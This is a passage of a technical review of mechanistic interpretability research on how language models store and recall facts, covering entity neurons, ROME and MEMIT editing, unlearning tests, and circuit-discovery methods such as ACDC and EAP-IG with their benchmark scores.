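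In Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers, 99 percent of the top neurons were in the first six. The top neuron for Barack Obama was neuron 10,941 in layer 2. Multiplying its activation by −3 cut the model's recall of facts about Obama from 1.0 to 0.123, on a scale that compares it with recall for unknown names. Recall for Trump stayed at 0.996. Of the 200 cells, 131 passed this test. The test is harsher than ablation because it removes the neuron's usual contribution and also adds three times the opposite. Recall could therefore fall sharply even if the model could still recall the facts with the neuron removed.

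The second test reversed the first. The researchers replaced the name in a question with "X", set the vector at "X" to an average over entities, and then activated one cell. With the Obama cell active, "Who is the spouse of X?" should give "Michelle". They used 109 questions that the model could answer when given the real name, and counted an answer as correct if its first token was among the model's top five predictions.

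| What the researchers put at "X" | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| The average vector only | 1.8% |
| The average vector and another entity's cell | 1.8% |
| The average vector and the right cell | 63.3% |

Activating one neuron was enough for 41 of the 79 entities in this test, and activating several raised that only to 42. This is strong evidence that a single neuron can steer the model towards a particular entity. The size of the effect may be overstated, though, because the researchers tried nine strengths for each entity and reported the best. The strongest setting pushed the activation 200 times as far from the average as the real name does, which may put the model in a state that no prompt produces.

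Most misspellings of "Barack Obama" led to the same top neuron. "FBI" and its full form also shared a top neuron, as did "Paris" in several scripts. The researchers take this as a sign that the neurons respond to identity rather than to a string of characters. On their list, Japan shares a neuron with the Empire of Japan, but Madrid also shares one with the football club Atlético de Madrid, and Troy with Helen of Troy. The names in each pair end in the same word, and the researchers measured activations at the end of the name, so at least some neurons may respond partly to that word. Checking recall for an unrelated entity such as Trump would not reveal this.

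The causal results were much weaker outside Qwen2.5. Its instruction-tuned version had the same top neuron for 190 of the 200 entities, but that model started from the same weights. In Qwen3-8B the top neurons were still in early layers, but the tests separated target and control entities less clearly. In the other four models the top neurons were spread more widely and were in later layers, and few of them passed both tests.

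| Model | Cells that passed the suppression test, of 200 | Of those, cells that passed the activation test |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 131 | 75 |
| OLMo-7B | 37 | 23 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 5 |
| Mistral-7B | 40 | 5 |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | 33 | 12 |

Seventy-five entities pass for Qwen2.5-7B because the activation test here used up to five neurons and a looser criterion based on the answer's probability. Even OLMo's result is less clear-cut than it looks from the numbers, because suppressing a cell also harmed recall for the control entity.

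### Several layers for one fact

Hochman and colleagues (June 2026) asked which layers have to process a name before the model can state a given fact about it. They tested LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, each on 2,000 facts it could complete correctly. Their method combines two kinds of patching.

The first, "lock", takes the vectors at the name after some layer and copies them into the same positions in every later layer. The later layers then can't change these vectors, but other positions in the prompt can still use them. If the model still answers correctly, it didn't need to process the name any further. For Angela Merkel, this first worked at layer 9.

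The second, "isolate", is the skipping test from the previous section. It fills the skipped layers with activations from the prompt about Bill Gates. If the path is layers 4 and 8, the original embedding of "Angela Merkel" goes straight into layer 4, and the output of layer 4 goes straight into layer 8. Anything the other tokens receive from the skipped layers supports "English".

A greedy search builds the path by making the longest jump that works at each step. From the embeddings, the longest jump that still gave "German" was to layer 4, since a jump to layer 5 gave "English". From layer 4, the longest jump that worked was to layer 8. The search continues until locking the name's vectors preserves the right answer. To find an alternative path, Hochman and colleagues repeated the search without requiring it to end by layer 9, which allowed longer jumps into deeper layers.

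| | LLaMA 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Layers in the model | 32 | 36 |
| Earliest layer at which locking works (average) | 4.61 | 7.97 |
| Steps in the main path, counting the embedding (average) | 5.91 | 7.97 |
| Main paths that skip at least one layer | 33.1% | 78.6% |
| Average skip in main paths, in layers | 0.7 | 2.0 |
| Facts with a different alternative path | 80.1% | 82.7% |
| Steps in the alternative path (average) | 9.47 | 10.47 |
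| Last layer of the alternative path (average) | 13.93 | 18.06 |
| Average skip in alternative paths, in layers | 6.46 | 10.4 |

The main finding is that recalling a fact usually takes several layers, and more than one path through them works. The evidence that the main paths skip layers is weaker in LLaMA, where two thirds of them skip none. In each model, joining the start of one path to the end of the other produced another working path for about a third of prompts. There are probably more working paths than the search found, because a greedy search can miss combinations.

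Even the last vector on the path was often not enough. When Hochman and colleagues gave the later layers only that vector and replaced everything earlier at the name with the counterfactual, LLaMA failed on 44.5 percent of facts and Qwen3 on 56 percent. Evidently, necessary information had also reached other tokens from earlier layers. In about 15 percent of paths, this information was needed as early as layer 0, which the researchers did not expect. So the fact that locking works at "kel" after layer 9 does not show that "German" is complete there.

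Where the alternative paths end depends on the method. In a variant of "isolate", the skipped layers received the latest vector on the path instead of Bill Gates's activations. The main paths barely changed, but the alternative ones ended about four layers deeper in LLaMA and three in Qwen3. Hochman and colleagues also acknowledge that the model may never use the alternative paths on an ordinary prompt.

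Hochman and colleagues conclude that the model stores each fact across several layers. But their experiment, which moves whole layers around, shows only that several layers must process the name. One layer could hold the link from Merkel to German, while earlier layers assemble the input that its key responds to and later layers convert the result into a form that attention can use. Hochman and colleagues list all three roles as possible for a layer on a path, but their test doesn't distinguish between them.

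### One neuron or many layers?

The entity-cell study suggests that its cells "gate access to distributed factual circuits", and it does not claim that they contain the facts. This could explain how a single neuron restores facts about Obama even though a fact can need five or more layers. An early neuron could write "this is Merkel" into the stream, and later layers could then supply her mother tongue, birthplace and profession. The depths fit this order, since most of Qwen2.5's cells are in the first six layers and the main paths in the other study tend to run a little further.

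The two studies' findings are still in some tension. Hochman and colleagues also looked for a point on each path where they could get the model to spell out the entity's full name from its vector. They found one in only 12.9 percent of the main paths in LLaMA and 9.1 percent in Qwen3. That is surprisingly rare if recall begins with a clear identity signal, though their decoding tool may have missed it. The studies also got their clearest results in different models. The entity-cell tests gave weak results in versions of the two models that Hochman and colleagues used, and neither study reports computation paths for Qwen2.5-7B. The studies may describe models that organise recall differently.

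An experiment combining the methods in Qwen2.5-7B could settle much of this. It would replace a name with "X", activate the name's entity cell, and lock the vector at the "X" position right after the cell's layer. If the model still answered correctly, the facts would have to be in the cell's own output or in the attention heads that read it. If the model failed with the vector locked but succeeded when the later layers ran normally, the cell would be an access point, and the later layers would be supplying the facts or making them usable.

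To separate those last two possibilities, the researcher could find the paths for several facts about the same person and disable one later layer at a time. Losing only Merkel's mother tongue would suggest that the layer contributes something specific to that fact, while losing every fact about her would suggest that the model is still identifying her at that layer. The researcher could also use the paths to test whether the cell is necessary. If the model can reach "German" by a path that skips the cell's layer, it doesn't need the cell to recall that fact, even if reversing the cell's sign does a lot of damage on an ordinary run.

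## Does locating a fact show where to edit it?

If a middle MLP layer stores the link from Merkel to German, changing that layer's weights should change the model's answer. To test their tracing results, Meng and colleagues built Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which rewrites one association in one MLP layer, and checked whether it worked best at the locations that tracing had identified.

### Rewriting one association

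ROME changes only the second of the layer's two matrices, W, which turns the neurons' activations into the layer's output. It treats the whole vector of activations as a key and the output as a value, whereas Geva and Schuster's group gave each neuron its own key. The new matrix is

W′ = W + L (C⁻¹k)ᵀ, where L = (v − Wk) / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

- k is the key for the subject, such as the activations at "kel".
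- v is the value that the layer should now output for k.
- C = KKᵀ, where the columns of K are the keys already in use. It records which directions are common among them. Meng and colleagues estimated it from Wikipedia text.
- L is the error that W makes on the new pair, v − Wk, divided by a number that makes the correction exactly the right size.

The formula solves a least-squares problem, assuming that training has already made WK as close as possible to the stored values. ROME chooses the matrix W′ that minimises the squared error on the old pairs while satisfying W′k = v exactly. Setting the derivative to zero gives (W′ − W)C = Lkᵀ, and the condition W′k = v determines L.

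Suppose W is the identity matrix, C = diag(2, 1), k = (1, 1) and v = (3, 1). This C would arise if the old keys were (1, 0) twice and (0, 1) once. Then C⁻¹k = (1/2, 1) and the denominator is 3/2. The error is (3, 1) − (1, 1) = (2, 0), so L = (4/3, 0). The new matrix has rows (5/3, 4/3) and (0, 1).

| Key | Output before the edit | Output after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (3, 1) |
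| (2, −1) | (2, −1) | (2, −1) |
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (5/3, 0) |
| (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (4/3, 1) |

The edit changes the output for any key x by L multiplied by (C⁻¹k)ᵀx. For (2, −1) that product is zero, so the output stays the same. The other two keys overlap with k, so their outputs change as a side effect. In a real model, the key for another German politician could overlap with Merkel's in this way. C shifts more of the unwanted change to rarer keys. Here the output for the common key (1, 0) changes by 2/3 and the output for the rarer key (0, 1) by 4/3. Without C, both would change by 1, and the total squared change over the three old keys would be 3 instead of about 2.67.

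ROME gets k by averaging the activations at the subject's last token over texts with different random openings. It gets v by searching for an output that makes the model give the new answer, with a penalty for changing what the model predicts after "Angela Merkel is a". This search does not involve finding the old fact. A successful edit therefore shows that the layer can deliver a new answer, but not that it supplied the old one.

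### How well the edits work

Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false statements, such as "Pierre Curie worked in medicine" (he was a physicist). After ROME edited GPT-2 XL to store the Curie statement, the model completed a reworded prompt by crediting him with the first vaccine, but still described another physicist, Robert Millikan, as an astronomer. Edits carried over to reworded prompts best when made at layer 18, close to layer 17, where the averaged traces peaked.

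ROME edits one fact at a time. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) introduced MEMIT, which inserts thousands of facts at once and spreads the changes over several layers (3 to 8 in GPT-J). *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) explains that ROME requires the new association to hold exactly, while MEMIT only minimises the squared error on old and new associations together. With the numbers above, MEMIT's single-layer rule would send k to (2.2, 1) instead of (3, 1) and would disturb the other keys less.

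The table shows how often the model ranked the new answer above the old one, and how often it still ranked the right answer higher for similar, unedited subjects.

| | GPT-2 XL, unedited | GPT-2 XL, one ROME edit | GPT-J, unedited | GPT-J, 10,000 ROME edits | GPT-J, 10,000 MEMIT edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New answer, original prompt | 22.2% | 100% | 15.2% | 50.2% | 98.9% |
| New answer, reworded prompt | 24.7% | 96.4% | 17.7% | 50.4% | 88.6% |
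| Right answer, similar subjects | 78.1% | 75.4% | 83.5% | 50.2% | 73.7% |

Most edits survive rewording by this measure, but the measure is lenient because the new answer only has to be more probable than the old one. After a ROME edit to GPT-2 XL, the new answer's probability was 97.9 percentage points higher than the old one's on the original prompt and 62.7 points higher on rewordings. Making many edits in a row also damages the model. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) applied MEMIT to GPT-J one fact at a time and found that answers about similar subjects got steadily worse and that the model lost some of the earlier edits.

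An edit that survives rewording has not necessarily changed everything that follows from the fact. Multi-step questions are a harder test, and the CounterFact scores don't include them. Suppose ROME has changed Merkel's mother tongue to French, and the prompt asks for the mother tongue of the chancellor who followed Gerhard Schröder. The edit takes effect only if something close to Merkel's key appears at the edited layer. The prompt doesn't contain her name, so the model may not identify her until a later layer, if at all. The edit will therefore probably fail on many such questions. It also works in only one direction. Meng and colleagues note that changing "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" doesn't change "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle", so changing both takes two edits.

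### Do the traces predict which layer to edit?

The match between layers 17 and 18 is between averages over many facts. If traces show where a particular fact is stored, they should also predict where that fact is easiest to edit. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested this on 652 facts that GPT-J completes correctly. Many of these facts had their largest tracing effects outside layers 4 to 9, the layers that editing methods usually change.

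For each fact, the researchers recorded the tracing effect at each layer, as a fraction of the probability that the noise had removed. They then used ROME to insert a false answer at one of nine layers, starting again from the original model each time, and computed

Rewrite score = (P_after − P_before) / (1 − P_before)

where P is the probability of the false answer. An edit that raises it from 0.02 to 0.99 scores 0.97/0.98, or about 0.99.

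At layer 6, which ROME edits by default in GPT-J, facts with larger tracing effects were slightly harder to edit (a correlation of −0.13). At most other layers the correlation was close to zero. In a regression over all the edits, the choice of layer explained 94.7 percent of the variation in rewrite scores. Adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8 percent.

These percentages overstate the contrast. ROME's average score was above 96 percent at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for the traces to predict. Failure at the last layer is expected because no later attention layer can carry the edit to the end of the prompt. That one layer probably accounts for much of the 94.7 percent. Scores on reworded prompts are more informative, because the choice of layer explained only 27.9 percent of their variation. Adding the traces still raised that figure to only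 30.3 percent.

Hase and colleagues also looked for kinds of editing that the traces might predict better. It made no real difference to erase the true answer instead of inserting a false one, or to restrict the analysis to 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers. The relation was closest when they trained the model to give the right answer despite noise on the subject, which is almost the same task as in causal tracing. The traces then explained up to 3.2 percent more of the variation. Results were similar in GPT-2 XL, with a second set of facts, and with a method that sets activations to zero instead of restoring them. All these tests used short English prompts and models of at most 6 billion parameters.

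The traces may still help researchers choose which token to edit at. ROME works better on average at the subject's last token than elsewhere, as the traces suggest, though Hase and colleagues point out that nobody had checked this fact by fact. Researchers often use a default layer. For example, *CounterMoral* (2026), a study of editing moral judgements, applied ROME to GPT-2 XL at an editing library's preset layer, without causal tracing.

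### One fact, three layers

A trace can't reliably show which layer to edit if it changes with the wording. In *KNOWLEDGEDEBUGGER*, Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026) present a graphical tool for tracing and editing facts and use it to trace some rewordings in GPT-2 XL.

| Prompt | Traced layer, of 48 |
|---|---|
| "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of" | 12 |
| "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of" | 16 |
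| "The Eiffel Tower remains the most iconic structure in" | 20 |

For the Space Needle, tracing pointed to layer 18 with one prompt and layer 14 with two others. Benz and colleagues say other facts behaved similarly, but they give figures for only these two facts and six prompts. They call for a deeper study before drawing firm conclusions.

The sample is small, but two of the Eiffel Tower prompts make a useful comparison because both begin with "The Eiffel Tower". Attention copies only from earlier tokens, so the model computes the same activations at the tower's name in both prompts. Yet the traces differ by four layers. Random noise may account for part of the gap. Since the lookup is the same in both prompts, any remaining gap must come from how the rest of the prompt uses the information about the tower, which a trace measures together with the lookup.

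### Why an edit can work in the wrong place

Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can override information stored at another. If the original weights add 3 to the logit of "German" and an edited layer adds 8 to that of "French", the model answers "French", although the weights behind "German" are intact. Hase and colleagues see a difficulty with this idea, because later layers depend on receiving the right input from earlier ones, so where the new information enters should matter.

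Hochman and colleagues propose instead that the edit interrupts one of several steps needed for recall, which could change the answer no matter which step supplies the fact. This is hard to reconcile with their finding that most facts have alternative recall paths, which make many steps replaceable. ROME also succeeded at almost every layer that Hase and colleagues tried in GPT-J, including layer 25 of 28, and it seems unlikely that recalling most facts requires a step at every one of these layers.

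Overriding therefore looks like the better explanation for late edits, while both explanations could apply to early ones. One edit examined by Benz and colleagues also fits overriding. GPT-2 XL originally completed "Elon Musk was born in" with "South Africa", and "South" first became the logit lens's top-ranked token at layer 42. After a ROME edit at layer 17 to make the answer "Germany", the new answer ranked first from layer 24. If the edit had simply replaced the stored birthplace, the new answer should have emerged at about the same depth as the old one. A single example can't establish how edits usually work, but researchers could test the two explanations by finding each fact's computation path and comparing edits made at layers on that path with edits made at layers off it.

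### Does localisation help to remove information?

Under either explanation, the original fact can survive the edit. That may not matter when correcting an outdated answer, but it matters in unlearning, which aims to remove information such as private data from a trained model. If the weights still hold a phone number, further training or a different prompt may bring it back. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) hypothesises that edits are more robust at the MLP layers that look a fact up than at the later components that extract it, because editing only the later components leaves the fact in the residual stream, where an attacker could find another way to extract it.

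Testing such claims is difficult because nobody knows which weights hold a fact in an ordinary model. Using one localisation method to judge another shows only whether the two agree. Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (*LACUNA*, 2026) avoided this problem by choosing the storage location themselves. They further trained two OLMo models, with 1 and 7 billion parameters, on text that included details of 1,200 invented people. They split the people into six groups and assigned each group a random 5 percent of the eligible weights, with no overlap between groups. Text about a group could update only that group's weights, while ordinary text could update all of them.

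The researchers then used existing unlearning methods to remove the details of people from three groups and checked which weights had changed. Their precision score is the probability that a randomly chosen weight from the correct set shows more sign of editing than one from outside it, so 0.5 is chance. On email addresses in the smaller model, the best existing method, SimNPO, scored 0.515. SimNPO trains the model away from the unwanted answers, and it worked well when judged by the outputs alone. An "oracle" method that could edit only the correct weights scored 0.915.

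To test whether the edits had deleted the information, Boglioni and colleagues trained the edited models to answer questions about other people, then prompted them 200 times for the deleted details. The oracle leaked the fewest email addresses, while AlphaEdit, a descendant of ROME and MEMIT that also edits selected MLP layers, leaked a large share. For phone and driver's licence numbers, however, SimNPO resisted the attack as well as the oracle did.

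This is evidence that knowing the true location can help to erase information. It is compatible with the finding by Hase and colleagues that tracing scores don't help, because causal tracing may not give the true location. Boglioni and colleagues did not run causal tracing themselves, and relied on earlier work to choose AlphaEdit's layers. The size of the benefit is less certain, because the oracle also used a different training objective from SimNPO. The planted details were also scattered at random over individual weights, which is probably not how ordinary training stores a fact. Boglioni and colleagues accept that memories in ordinary models may not be very localised, and suggest confining sensitive data to known weights during training instead of searching for it afterwards.

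## How are circuits found?

Most of the experiments so far tested whether one part of a model matters. A circuit also contains connections, so researchers looking for one have to find which components pass information to which others.

### The model as a graph

Researchers start by treating the model as a computation graph. The nodes are the input embeddings, attention heads, MLP layers and final output, and an edge is what one node passes to a later one. Every component adds its output to the residual stream, so the input to a later component is a sum that includes every earlier output. Each node therefore has an edge to every later node. A researcher can change a single edge by changing the earlier node's term in one later node's input and leaving that term unchanged in the input to every other node.

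The graph has many edges. A head computes its query, key and value separately, so each earlier component has three edges to it. GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers, each with 12 heads and one MLP layer, has 32,491 edges. Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers of 32 heads each, has about 1.6 million by the same count. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) point out in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* that the graph can also be finer, with a node for every neuron or every token position.

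### Testing one connection

Patching a head's output affects everything that reads it, so the result doesn't show which reader mattered. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) used path patching to separate them. The paper studied how GPT-2 small chooses "Mary" in sentences like the earlier one about John giving a book, a task called indirect object identification (IOI). Suppose the sender is a head that directs the name movers' attention, and the receiver is one name mover. Path patching takes four runs:

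1. Run the model on the original prompt and save every activation.
2. Do the same with a counterfactual prompt.
3. Run the original prompt again with the sender's output replaced by its counterfactual value and every other head held at its original value. Record what the receiver would now compute.
4. Run the original prompt once more, give the receiver the recorded value, and measure the change in the logit difference.

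In the third run, the other heads are fixed, so the sender's change can't reach the receiver through them. It can still pass through MLP layers, which the method recomputes, so the measured connection includes those routes. The first two runs can be reused for every test on the same pair of prompts, and each new connection needs at most two more runs.

Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the method to any set of paths. Take a network with two layers, f₀ and f₁, that each add their output to a stream:

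G(x) = f₁(f₀(x) + x) + f₀(x) + x

The input x appears four times, once for each path from input to output. With each copy labelled separately, the output is f₁(f₀(x₃) + x₂) + f₀(x₁) + x₀. To test the claim that the second layer does not use the first layer's output, a researcher sets x₃ to the counterfactual input and the other copies to the original. If the claim is right, the output stays the same.

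Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues applied this to the standard account of induction heads, using a two-layer model without MLP layers. The paths in the standard account explained 28.2 percent of the effect of the model's two induction heads on ordinary web text, where 0 percent is as inaccurate as claiming that the heads don't matter. The figure rose to 48.6 percent when they revised the account, mainly by adding paths through first-layer heads that attend to their own position. The measure is strict because it adds up the size of the error on every token, so errors in opposite directions can't cancel. Still, the standard account of the field's best-known circuit considerably simplified what this small model did.

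### Pruning the graph automatically

Path patching requires a hypothesis about which paths matter. Conmy and colleagues automated the search for these paths with ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery). The algorithm starts with the whole graph and works backwards from the output. At each node it tests the incoming edges one at a time, replacing what the edge carries with its value from a counterfactual prompt. It then compares the pruned graph's predictions with the full model's using the KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. If removing the edge raises the divergence by less than a threshold τ, the edge stays out for the rest of the search.

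For example, suppose that τ is 0.01 and the divergence is 0.030 after the removals so far. An edge is removed if its removal raises the divergence to 0.034, but kept if its removal would raise it to 0.060. A lower threshold gives a larger circuit because fewer edges are removed.

Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC on circuits already worked out by hand. One of these circuits lets GPT-2 small continue prompts like "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 edges, all of which the manual analysis had also found. It was less reliable on other tasks, where the results changed with the choice of metric and corrupted prompts. It also tended to miss components that work against the right answer.

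In one task, the order in which ACDC tested the edges also affected the result. The max(A, B) model from the section on patching shows how this can happen. If ACDC tests A first, it removes A because B still supplies the output, then keeps B because the output now depends on it. If it tests B first, it keeps A instead. Either circuit reproduces the model's output but omits a working part.

The main obstacle is computing time, because ACDC may need to run the model on the prompts once for every edge. At one second per run, this could take nine hours for GPT-2 small and 18 days for Llama 3.1 8B.

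### Replacing patches with gradients

Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed in 2023, estimates the results of all these patches at once. Let m(a) be the output measure as a function of one activation, where a is its normal value and a′ its counterfactual value. For a small change, a function is close to a straight line with the same slope:

m(a′) ≈ m(a) + (a′ − a) · ∂m/∂a

The indirect effect is the normal output minus the patched one, so

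IE = m(a) − m(a′) ≈ (a − a′) · ∂m/∂a

The estimated effect is the dot product of the change in the activation and the gradient. Suppose an activation is (2, 1) on the normal prompt and (0, 2) on the counterfactual prompt, and the gradient of the logit difference is (0.5, −1). The change from the counterfactual activation to the normal one is (2, −1), so the estimated effect is 2 × 0.5 + (−1) × (−1) = 2.

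This takes little compute because backpropagation, the algorithm that computes gradients during training, gives the gradient for every activation in a single backward pass. The researcher needs one forward pass for the normal activations, one for the counterfactual activations, and the backward pass, regardless of the number of components.

Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, applied the idea to edges and called it edge attribution patching (EAP). For an edge from component u to component v, the estimate is

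IE(u → v) ≈ (a_u − a′_u) · ∂m/∂(input of v)

The output of u is one term in the sum that forms v's input, so changing it changes that input by the same amount. Multiplying this change by the gradient at v's input gives the approximate effect on the answer. Averaged over the tasks tested, EAP recovered the circuits from earlier studies better than the other methods, including ACDC.

Those circuits are an imperfect ground truth, though. Conmy and colleagues warn that the people who found them by hand probably included unnecessary edges and missed some important ones. The manual circuit for IOI has 1,041 edges.

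### When the gradient is zero

Attribution patching's straight-line approximation can fail badly when the change is large. Suppose the output depends on an activation a through m(a) = min(a, 1), which rises until a reaches 1 and is flat afterwards. The activation is 4 on the normal prompt and 0 on the counterfactual one. Patching would lower the output from 1 to 0, so the true effect is 1. But the gradient at 4 is zero, so the estimate is (4 − 0) × 0 = 0. Attribution patching would rank this activation last, although the whole output depends on it.

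Attention can saturate in this way. If a head already gives "Mary" 99.9 percent of its attention, a slightly stronger match changes almost nothing, while a different prompt could move all the attention elsewhere. The estimate can also be too large. With m(a) = max(a − 3, 0) and the same two activations, the true effect is again 1, but the gradient at 4 is 1, so the estimate is 4.

EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) reduces both errors by averaging the gradient over Z points between the two values:

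IE ≈ (a − a′) · (1/Z) Σ_{z=1}^{Z} ∂m/∂a, with the gradient taken at a′ + (z/Z)(a − a′)

In the min(a, 1) example, five steps give the points 0.8, 1.6, 2.4, 3.2 and 4. The gradient is 1 at the first and 0 at the others, so the average is 0.2 and the estimate is 4 × 0.2 = 0.8. With more steps, the estimate approaches the true value of 1, because adding up a function's slope along a path gives its total change. The score that Dai and colleagues used to find knowledge neurons relies on the same fact, with zero in place of the counterfactual value.

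EAP-IG has two versions. EAP-IG-activations moves the activations from one value to the other, one layer at a time, so the computation it needs grows with both the number of steps and the number of layers. EAP-IG-inputs moves only the input embeddings, and the model computes the rest from those, which takes a few passes in total. The guarantee just described doesn't hold for EAP-IG-inputs, because an activation inside the model needn't move in a straight line when the embeddings do. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) instead proposes a second-order correction, which accounts for how the gradient changes.

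Missing a single edge can be enough to stop a circuit from reproducing the model's behaviour. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) compared circuits of about 250 edges found by EAP, EAP-IG and activation patching on subject-verb agreement. The EAP circuit shared more nodes and edges with the activation patching circuit than the EAP-IG circuit did, but it reproduced the model's behaviour poorly, while the EAP-IG circuit reproduced it well. The likely reason is that EAP missed the edge from the input embeddings to the first MLP layer. On IOI, the smallest EAP circuit that included 90 percent of the manually found nodes recovered none of the model's behaviour.

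### From scores to a circuit

The whole procedure, applied to the Merkel prompt, would look like this:

1. Choose a task, such as naming a person's mother tongue, and collect prompts that the model completes correctly. Pair each with a counterfactual prompt of the same length, such as the one about Emmanuel Macron.
2. Score every edge on every pair, with EAP-IG or another method.
3. Average each edge's scores over the pairs.
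4. Keep the edges with the highest averages. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, describe the usual practice as taking the smallest set that reaches a target, generally at least 80 percent of the model's behaviour.
5. Test the circuit on prompts that played no part in the scoring, with everything outside it ablated.

Choices made at several of these steps can change the circuit. An edge that scores 2 on half of the pairs and −2 on the other half averages zero and is dropped, even though it matters on every pair. Ranking edges by signed score favours those that help the right answer, while ranking by absolute size also keeps those that oppose it. The top edges may not form a connected route from the input to the output. In that case, the researcher can build the circuit backwards from the output, adding the best edge that connects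 to it at each step.

### Measuring faithfulness

The test in step 5 needs a score. A common one is

Faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(G) − m(∅))

Here m is the average logit difference, such as the logit of "German" minus that of "French". G is the full model. C is the circuit, with every component outside it set to its counterfactual value, and ∅ is the empty circuit, with every component in the model set to its counterfactual value. The empty circuit behaves like the model on the Macron prompt, so m(∅) is usually negative.

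If the full model scores 3.0, the empty circuit −1.0 and the circuit 2.2, faithfulness is (2.2 + 1.0) / (3.0 + 1.0) = 0.8. The circuit recovers 80 percent of the difference in score between the two prompts.

The score can exceed 1 because models contain components that make the right answer less likely. A circuit that leaves those out might have a logit difference of 3.8 instead of 3.0, which gives a faithfulness of 1.2. The score falls below 0 when the circuit does worse than the empty one. For example, a logit difference of −1.4 would give a score of −0.1. Rai and colleagues found a negative score in an instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, where a circuit for addition scored 0.92 on addition but −0.17 on a task of identifying which object is in which box.

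A score near 1 can also hide errors, because m is an average. A circuit that overshoots on half of the prompts and undershoots by as much on the rest gets a perfect score. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues warn of this kind of cancellation, so their own measure uses absolute errors. The score also depends on the prompts and the type of ablation, so both must be the same when comparing methods.

### A common benchmark

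The *Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark* (*MIB*; Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) provides a common test. It fixes the prompts, their counterfactuals and the metrics, and includes a hidden test set for submissions. One track is for finding circuits, and the other is for finding variables inside activations, such as the digit carried in an addition.

Both tracks use the language models GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. The tasks are IOI, two-digit arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object mentioned in the prompt, and school science questions from the ARC dataset. The variable track adds prompts about a city's country, continent and language.

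The circuit track measures faithfulness at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1 percent of the edges to all of them, to avoid favouring one size, and plots it against size. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under this curve, and higher is better. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1, and lower is better. If faithfulness were 0.5 over half of the range and 1.5 over the other half, the CPR would be 1 and the CMD 0.5. CMD is the better guide to whether a circuit explains what the model does, because it rewards circuits that behave like the model, while CPR rewards those that favour the right answer as strongly as possible.

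The table gives scores for IOI on the hidden test set. The last two rows are entries to a 2025 competition that used the benchmark.

| Method | CMD, GPT-2 small | CMD, Qwen2.5 | CPR, GPT-2 small | CPR, Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| Activation patching of each edge | 0.01 | 0.48 | 2.39 | 1.20 |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 1.26 | 0.27 |
| EAP-IG-inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 1.89 | 1.73 |
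| EAP-IG-activations | 0.02 | 0.01 | 1.84 | 1.61 |
| Hybrid ensemble | 0.03 | 0.02 | 2.43 | 1.88 |
| Selection by stable sign | 0.02 | 0.01 | 1.89 | 1.71 |

Averaging the gradients clearly helped in Qwen2.5, where plain EAP had a CPR no better than random. Across all tasks, Mueller and colleagues rank EAP-IG-inputs first, followed closely by EAP-IG-activations, EAP and a method that learns which edges to mask. Circuits made of whole nodes usually did worse, because including a node brings in all its outgoing edges.

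Patching every edge gives exact effects, yet oddly it did much worse in Qwen2.5 than EAP-IG, which only approximates them. Part of the reason may be that Mueller and colleagues used fewer prompts for exact patching because it is slow. They also point out that it tests each edge alone, which is a poor guide to what happens when thousands of edges are ablated together. EAP-IG also estimates edges separately, so this can't fully explain the gap. The researchers left exact patching out for the larger models, where it would have taken over a week.

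Mueller and colleagues trained a small six-layer model to solve IOI with a known circuit, a simplified version of one from earlier work. They then measured how well each method separated the circuit's edges from the others, on a scale where 0.5 is chance. EAP-IG-activations scored 0.81, EAP 0.73, EAP-IG-inputs 0.71 and exact patching only 0.28. EAP-IG-inputs, the overall winner, was slightly worse than plain EAP at finding the true circuit. Results from one model are not enough to overturn the overall ranking, but they are a reason not to treat high faithfulness as proof that a method has found the right edges.

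Very small circuits also have little effect on the areas. Circuits with under 1 percent of the edges occupy 1 percent of the horizontal axis, so a method whose circuits recovered nothing below that size and everything above it would still have a CMD of about 0.01. In GPT-2 small, 1 percent is about 325 edges. ACDC found a circuit of 68 edges, well below that, and circuits of that size are the ones a person could hope to understand.

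### The 2025 competition

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that three teams entered eight methods in the competition's circuit track. The hybrid ensemble averaged the scores from EAP, both versions of EAP-IG and a slower method that learns which edges to prune. Another team recalculated EAP-IG scores on many resamples of the prompts and dropped edges whose scores kept changing sign, which partly addresses the averaging problem described above. That team also controlled how many of the selected edges had positive scores.

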